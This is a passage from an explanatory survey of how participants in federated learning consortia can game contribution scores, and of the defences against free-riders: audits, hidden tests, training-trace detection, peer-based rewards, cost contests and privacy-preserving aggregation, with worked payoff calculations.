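To deal with the case where everyone contributes little, the consortium could require each member's model to label at least 70% of an agreed test set correctly, whatever the others achieve. Nobody would then lose access merely because a weaker member had left. The test set would need correct labels from an independent source and enough rare cases to be fair to members that specialize in them. Hospitals may find it hard to assemble such a set without sharing patient records.

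The minimum should also be modest. When the client in Saig and colleagues' experiments even slightly overestimated the model accuracy the contractor could achieve, the contractor's best response was to use the smallest dataset available. Underestimating did much less harm. Similarly, a hospital that expects to fail the test whatever it does has little reason to make the effort.

For a hospital with rare cases, the most useful protection is probably an appeal. An auditor who inspects the hospital's records and training logs can see that its scans are real, even though its labels disagree with everyone else's. Suppose the score lets such a hospital keep access 40% of the time and a free-rider 10% of the time, and an auditor then clears 95% of the honest hospitals that appeal and 5% of the free-riders. The hospital now keeps access 97% of the time and the free-rider 14.5% of the time. With appeals,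 contributing is worthwhile if access is worth at least $1.2(c-g)$ more than the outside option, compared with $3.3(c-g)$ without them.

Auditing only the members who appeal also takes less work than auditing everyone, since most typical members would never need to appeal. But the auditor has to see patient records, so the hospitals must find someone they all trust who is allowed to see those records under privacy law.

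## How participants can game a contribution score

The auditor in that arrangement reviews only the hospitals that appeal, so a free-rider with a good score is never audited. A participant games a score by raising its own, or lowering another participant's, without making the contribution the consortium wants to measure.

### What gaming exploits

Some scores rely on what members report about themselves. A hospital can overstate how many scans it trained on, which gives it more weight in federated averaging. It can also overstate its costs, which reduces the amount of data a cost-based rule requires from it. The server can't easily check either figure.

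Scores that measure agreement among members favour those with typical data. A hospital can therefore raise its score by leaving out its rare cases, or by predicting the other members' answers instead of learning from its own records. The shared model makes those answers easier to predict because it already reflects what the group has learned. In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that members with poor data could raise their scores under five scoring methods without getting better data.

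Registering duplicate identities helps a participant when each identity gets its own score or vote. Suppose two banks hold equivalent data, worth 8 whether the consortium has one copy or both. Each bank's Shapley value is 4. If one bank registers a subsidiary with the same data, three identities share the 8 equally, so that bank collects 5.3 and its rival gets 2.7. If three of a consortium's five members belonged to one firm, that firm would also control every majority vote. Leave-one-out scores don't reward duplication, because removing one copy of the data changes nothing. A consortium can prevent most duplication by checking who owns each applicant, but an open phone network can't do this.

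Members who rate one another can also collude to raise their scores. Suppose each of five members divides one point of credibility among the other four. If all contribute equally and rate honestly, each receives one point. If two members instead give their whole point to each other, they receive 1.75 each and the other three receive 0.5 each. Lyu and colleagues' credibility scheme limits this because a member's ratings also decide whose updates it buys, so the pair would miss the other members' updates. But a member who casts a false vote to expel someone faces no such drawback.

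Finally, a member may want to lower a rival's score. If the threshold for isolation depends on the group's average, lowering the rival's score makes everyone else less likely to be isolated. A competitor may also want the rival to lose access to the model. A member can do this because many scores measure what one member adds to a model that the others helped build, so changing one member's update can affect how useful another's appears.

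### How far scores can move

In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) first tested whether scores change when the server combines updates differently. They trained models for five members on CIFAR-10 photographs and repeated each experiment ten times. One score estimated each member's Shapley value, and the other measured how closely that member's update matched the direction of the combined update.

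The clearest change came when members' labels had different amounts of noise. The table compares the direction score under ordinary averaging and under Krum, which protects against attackers by using only the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

| Labels reassigned at random | Score under ordinary averaging | Score under Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.206 | 0.192 |
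| 75% | 0.193 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.212 |

Under Krum, the member with completely random labels scored higher than the member with correct ones. A consortium that adopted Krum for security could therefore isolate its best member.

In one test, a member with 51% of the data had the lowest estimated Shapley value under ordinary averaging and the highest under FedProx, a method designed for members with different data. But the estimates varied so much between repeats that this reversal could easily be due to chance. Pejo and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each method, so some differences may come from those settings rather than from how the server combined updates.

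One member then manipulated its update to raise its own score. This member knew the server's test data and could see the others' updates before the server combined them. That access would require running the server or intercepting network traffic, so the experiment shows a worst case.

On census data, manipulation over several rounds raised the member's estimated Shapley value by 236% on average when members had similar data, and by 39% when their data differed. Its leave-one-out score rose by more than 2,000% in both cases, but the score started close to zero and the absolute gain was less than 0.01.

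Lowering a rival's score required only 1–3% of the test data, though the attack was less reliable. It worked poorly on the census data when members had similar records, because an update that harms one such member tends to harm them all. On pictures of clothing, when members' data differed, it cut the target's estimated Shapley value by 36%. The attacker's own score fell more than its target's, and repeated attacks made the shared model noticeably worse. A firm might accept that to get a competitor expelled, but its partners would probably notice the damage.

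### Gaming or contribution?

When the member raised its own score, it often improved the shared model too. Pejo and colleagues argue that it then deserves the higher score, because its update was better by the measure everyone had agreed on.

If the test data represent everything the consortium wants from the model, the improvement in test performance reflects a useful contribution. But the member tailored its update to the test examples, so the model may do better on them without doing better on new patients. The server could check by testing the model on fresh examples. If the improvement remains, the member has contributed something useful; otherwise, it has gamed the score.

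A member that trains on the server's test examples may improve the shared model without using its own records. The server could have trained on those examples without the member's help. Withholding the model is supposed to bring in more data, so a consortium should not treat a better update as proof that a member contributed its own data.

### Better scores and worse models

Kim and colleagues distinguish between a metric, which determines rewards, and welfare, which is what the consortium wants from the model. A member games the metric if it raises the metric without raising welfare. The "price of gaming" is the share of attainable welfare that the group loses as a result.

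In a test of this, 30 members trained a model over 40 rounds to recognise ten kinds of clothing. The public score covered only five kinds. In one version, 30% of the members ignored the other five and fitted their models to the public test examples.

| Accuracy | Nobody games | 30% of members game |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds in the public score | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| Five other kinds | 89.8% | 86.2% |
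| Full test set | 87.7% | 88.8% |

Kim and colleagues define welfare as accuracy on the five other kinds, which gives a price of gaming of 4%. A consortium that cared only about overall accuracy would see a slight improvement. The members' behaviour is harmful if the neglected categories should count for more than their share of the test set, as rare cancers would in a hospital consortium. In a similar experiment, giving those categories 60% of the weight in the public score reduced the loss from 5.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

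Gaming did much more damage in a simulation that involved no training, where welfare fell from 0.95 to 0.33 when 30% of members gamed the metric. The metric also fell, from 0.95 to 0.36, which an operator could hardly miss, although Kim and colleagues say that the metric and participation still looked healthy. The clothing experiment is better evidence that gaming can go unnoticed.

They also derive the smallest penalty that deters a particular form of gaming. As with the contractual penalties described earlier, it equals the extra gain from gaming divided by the resulting increase in the detection rate.

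A penalty that is too high may also discourage useful cooperation that looks suspicious. Kim and colleagues state that the penalty needed to deter gaming never exceeds the level at which such cooperation stops, but their proof doesn't establish this. Suppose gaming brings a gain of 1 and raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points. Two hospitals that share expert annotators also gain 1 each, but their labels match so closely that the server flags them 50 percentage points more often. A penalty must reach 10 to deter gaming, but anything above 2 stops the hospitals from sharing annotators. Here, the consortium needs a better test before it raises the penalty.

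In the simulation, increasing penalties fivefold raised welfare only from 0.316 to 0.340. Participation barely changed, so the penalties did little harm, but they were too weak to prevent most of the damage.

### Audits and hidden tests

Random audits work best against lies about the amount of data, as long as members can't predict whom the auditor will visit. A hospital could still show 5,000 genuine scans that it never used for training. To detect this, the auditor would have to repeat some of the training and compare the result with the update the hospital sent.

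When the audit budget is limited, Kim and colleagues suggest next auditing the member whose audit would reduce gaming the most. This method achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction if each further audit reduces gaming by less than the one before. Collusion can break that condition. Two banks' records may look normal separately, and an auditor may find the copied data only by comparing them, so the second audit reduces gaming more than the first.

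Partial audits may also help a consortium judge how serious the gaming is. Audits of a quarter of the members ranked six gaming scenarios by damage almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but raised one false alarm. Auditing half the members gave a lower correlation of 0.77, so six scenarios are probably too few to show which audit rate is best.

Hidden tests let the server check members without visiting them. *FLET* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixes test tasks with real training tasks and doesn't tell members which are which. The server creates the tests from reference data, so it can detect free-riders that didn't do the work and fine them. It also tries to mislead free-riders by choosing what to reveal about each task's requirements.

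Suppose a tenth of the tasks are tests, and a member saves $c$ on each task it skips. If every skipped test leads to a fine, the fine must be at least $10c$ to make skipping unprofitable. Honest members also do about 11% more work to complete the same number of real tasks. The method fails if members can recognise the tests or warn one another about them. Tests may be hard to disguise in a consortium of hospitals that all know which model they are training.

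The server can also score members on secret test examples. It should then reveal only broad score bands, or delay the results, because exact scores after every round could help members work out what the hidden test rewards. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, reducing the weight of public tests from 100% to 20% shrank the gap between the metric and welfare from 0.058 to 0.011. But welfare also fell from 0.341 to 0.309, and participation from 67% to 60%, so the hidden tests did not give members enough reason to contribute.

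### Looking for traces of training

Privacy researchers have developed attacks that use a member's update to infer what data the member trained on. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) uses such attacks to detect free-riders, because an update with no trace of real data probably didn't come from training.

Two of the four tests use 100 labelled examples that the server sends every member each round to train on along with its own data. The server looks for signs of those examples in each update. The other two tests estimate the mix of labels behind an update. The first checks whether this mix changes between rounds as much as other members' mixes do. The second checks whether it looks like a blend of the group's overall mix and random noise, as a free-rider's would.

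Recasens and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of free-riders that a test catches with the share of flagged members who are free-riders, and have a maximum of 1. In a group of eight with one free-rider that closely imitated honest updates, the tests scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10 when members had similar data, but between 0.20 and 0.66 when their data differed greatly. On CIFAR-100, the blend test scored 1.00 even when the data differed greatly, perhaps because 100 categories give it more to compare.

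These scores come from groups that contained a free-rider. Three of the tests flag any member more than one standard deviation from the group's average. If every member were honest and the results followed a bell curve, such a test would still flag about a third of them each round, so a probation rule would be essential.

A free-rider can adapt by training only on the examples that the server sends. This fooled one of the two tests that use those examples, but the other still detected the free-rider. However, Recasens and colleagues designed their tests to catch free-riders who have no data. A large hospital that trains on a tenth of its scans would probably pass, because it leaves genuine traces of training.

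*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) considers members that have data and may train honestly at first, then submit fake updates, perhaps only in some rounds. Checking each round separately can catch these updates, whereas a score averaged over many rounds lets members keep getting credit for their early work. The study assumes that the server is honest and that free-riders are a minority, since a model trained mostly by free-riders would be unlikely to improve.

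### Rewards for honest effort

A consortium can also try to make honest effort the most profitable choice. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, reward members for collecting data that bring their mix of cases closer to a reference mix. If the reference is half healthy scans and half tumours, a hospital with 80% healthy scans has a distance of 0.3 from it. The server compares each member $k$ with a randomly chosen peer $k'$ and pays

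$$f\left(\frac{Q}{\Phi\,\delta_k^2 + \Phi\,\delta_{k'}^2 + \Upsilon}\right),$$

where $\delta_k$ and $\delta_{k'}$ are the two members' distances, $Q$ is an amount that the server sets, and $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$ depend on the training process. The function $f$ rises with its input, so a member earns more when it and its peer are closer to the reference. The denominator is a limit on how much the two members' models can differ in performance on the server's test data.

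Pang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if one member's effort has only a limited effect on the others' payoffs. In their simulations, a member earned less when it departed from the level of effort calculated to be best for it. When collecting data is too expensive, there can also be an equilibrium in which nobody takes part.

Choosing the peer at random makes it harder for pairs to coordinate, but it doesn't stop the whole group from coordinating. The server can't measure the members' true distances from the reference. If it used the gap between their models instead, members that all returned the shared model unchanged would have no gap and earn the highest payment. The rule also pays a specialist clinic less because its patients are unusual.

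*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) addresses lies about costs. In its model, a member working alone would use $m^* = \sqrt{K/c}$ records, where $K$ reflects the difficulty of the task and $c$ is the cost per record. The server penalises members that depart from this amount, which makes $m^*$ their best choice in the consortium too. But the server calculates $m^*$ from the cost each member reports, so a hospital that claims four times its true cost halves the amount of data expected from it.

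To discourage this, each member pays the server its estimated gain from collaborating. After training, the server randomly assigns members to groups of three, and the member in each group who reported the middle cost receives three times the other members' average payment. The other two end up no better off than if they had trained alone.

Reporting costs honestly is the best strategy if each member believes its cost is equally likely to be above or below anyone else's. A member with the median cost has a 50% chance of landing between two random rivals, but a member whose cost is higher than 90% of the others' has only an 18% chance. A small hospital that knew its costs were unusually high could improve its odds by reporting a lower figure, although it would owe more data. Only one member in each group can win, so if everyone expects a 50% chance, they are too optimistic on average.

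Bornstein and colleagues tested the contest with rival costs centred on each member's true cost, which builds the favourable belief into the experiment. In a test with ten members classifying skin lesions, the average loss was 66% lower than when members trained alone, counting model error, data costs and payments. The method still requires the server to know how much data each member really used. It prevents a hospital from exaggerating its costs, but not from claiming to have trained on 800 images when it used 80.

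| Defence | What the server needs | What must be true of members | Individual updates needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | An auditor who may inspect records | They can't predict the audits | Only to check training |
| Hidden test tasks | Reference data and convincing disguises | They don't warn one another | Yes, for the test tasks |
| Traces of training | Labelled examples for two of the tests | Most are honest, for tests that compare members | Yes |
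| Comparison with a random peer | Test data with the desired mix | They don't all coordinate | Yes |
| Penalty with a cost contest | True data amounts and power to collect payments | They don't know one another's costs and have similar data | No, if someone verifies the amounts |

### When privacy hides the updates

Many consortia want to keep the server from seeing individual updates, because these can reveal information about patients or customers. Secure aggregation does this by having members add random numbers that cancel out in the total. For example, one hospital adds 7 to a parameter and another subtracts 7, which hides both original values from the server but leaves their sum unchanged.

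The server can then train the shared model but can't score its members in the usual way, because it can't compare one member's update with the rest or calculate the total without that member. Scoring conflicts with privacy especially directly in Recasens and colleagues' tests, because a server that can check a hospital's training can also estimate how common each diagnosis is among the hospital's patients.

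One compromise is to reveal totals for small groups. With 16 members in a 4 × 4 grid, the server could see each row's total in one round and each column's in the next. A single free-rider would weaken one row and one column, and the server would find it where they cross. Two free-riders in different rows and columns would leave four suspects. Recasens and colleagues note that group methods are usually less accurate than inspecting each update, while methods that compare encrypted updates are accurate but too slow for most practical uses.

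Another proposal uses two servers, one that knows the members' identities and one that inspects their updates without names. The servers would have to combine their information to exclude a free-rider, so members must trust them not to combine it in other cases. Sealed hardware could instead calculate the scores and release only the results, but members would have to trust the hardware and its software.

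Members can also protect themselves by adding noise to their training. When honest members did this, Recasens and colleagues' tests based on the server's examples scored no more than 0.25, compared with 0.22 for a test that simply flagged all eight members. The tests based on label mixes did better, scoring between 0.16 and 0.98 depending on how the free-rider faked its updates and how much noise the others added.

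In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, noise had a smaller effect on the damage from gaming. Gaming reduced accuracy on the neglected categories by 5.4 percentage points without noise and by 6.3 points with the most noise they tried.

### How much auditing is enough?

The score condition from the previous section shows what a consortium would need to make faking unprofitable. Suppose access is worth $3c$ more than the outside option, and a member that contributes keeps access 95% of the time. An idle member keeps access half the time. A skilled faker spends $0.1c$ on its disguise and keeps access 80% of the time. Their expected payoffs, compared with the outside option, are:

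| Choice | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | $0.95 \times 3c - c$ | $1.85c$ |
| Do nothing | $0.5 \times 3c$ | $1.5c$ |
| Fake a contribution | $0.8 \times 3c - 0.1c$ | $2.3c$ |

The score deters participants from idling but not from faking contributions, which yields a payoff $0.45c$ higher than contributing does. Without audits or fines, removing this advantage would require access to be worth $6c$ or faking to cost at least $0.55c$.

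Suppose instead that the consortium audits some of the members that pass the score before it gives them the model, and excludes those that fail the audit. If audits never make mistakes, checking 19% of these members is enough. The faker then keeps access 65% of the time, and its payoff falls to $1.85c$. Less accurate audits have to be more frequent:

| Fakers who fail an audit | Contributors who fail an audit | Share of passing members to audit |
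|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 19% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 20% | No amount is enough |

The consortium could instead fine every member with a failing score. The fine would have to be $3c$, because a faker fails only 15 percentage points more often than a contributor. A typical contributor would pay $0.15c$ on average. But an honest hospital that kept access only 40% of the time because its data was unusual would lose $1.6c$ by joining and contributing, so it would stay out.

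Fining only members that fail an accurate audit avoids this problem and lets the consortium audit less. The fine must be larger if the audit comes after the faker has received a copy of the model it can keep.

| Share of passing members audited | Fine if the faker also loses access | Fine if the faker keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | None | $3.0c$ |
| 10% | $2.6c$ | $5.6c$ |
| 5% | $8.3c$ | $11.3c$ |
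| 1% | $53c$ | $56c$ |

Auditing a tenth of the members, backed by a moderate fine, seems feasible for a consortium of hospitals or banks. Auditing only 1% would require a fine of more than 50 times the cost of contributing, which a small hospital might be unable to pay.
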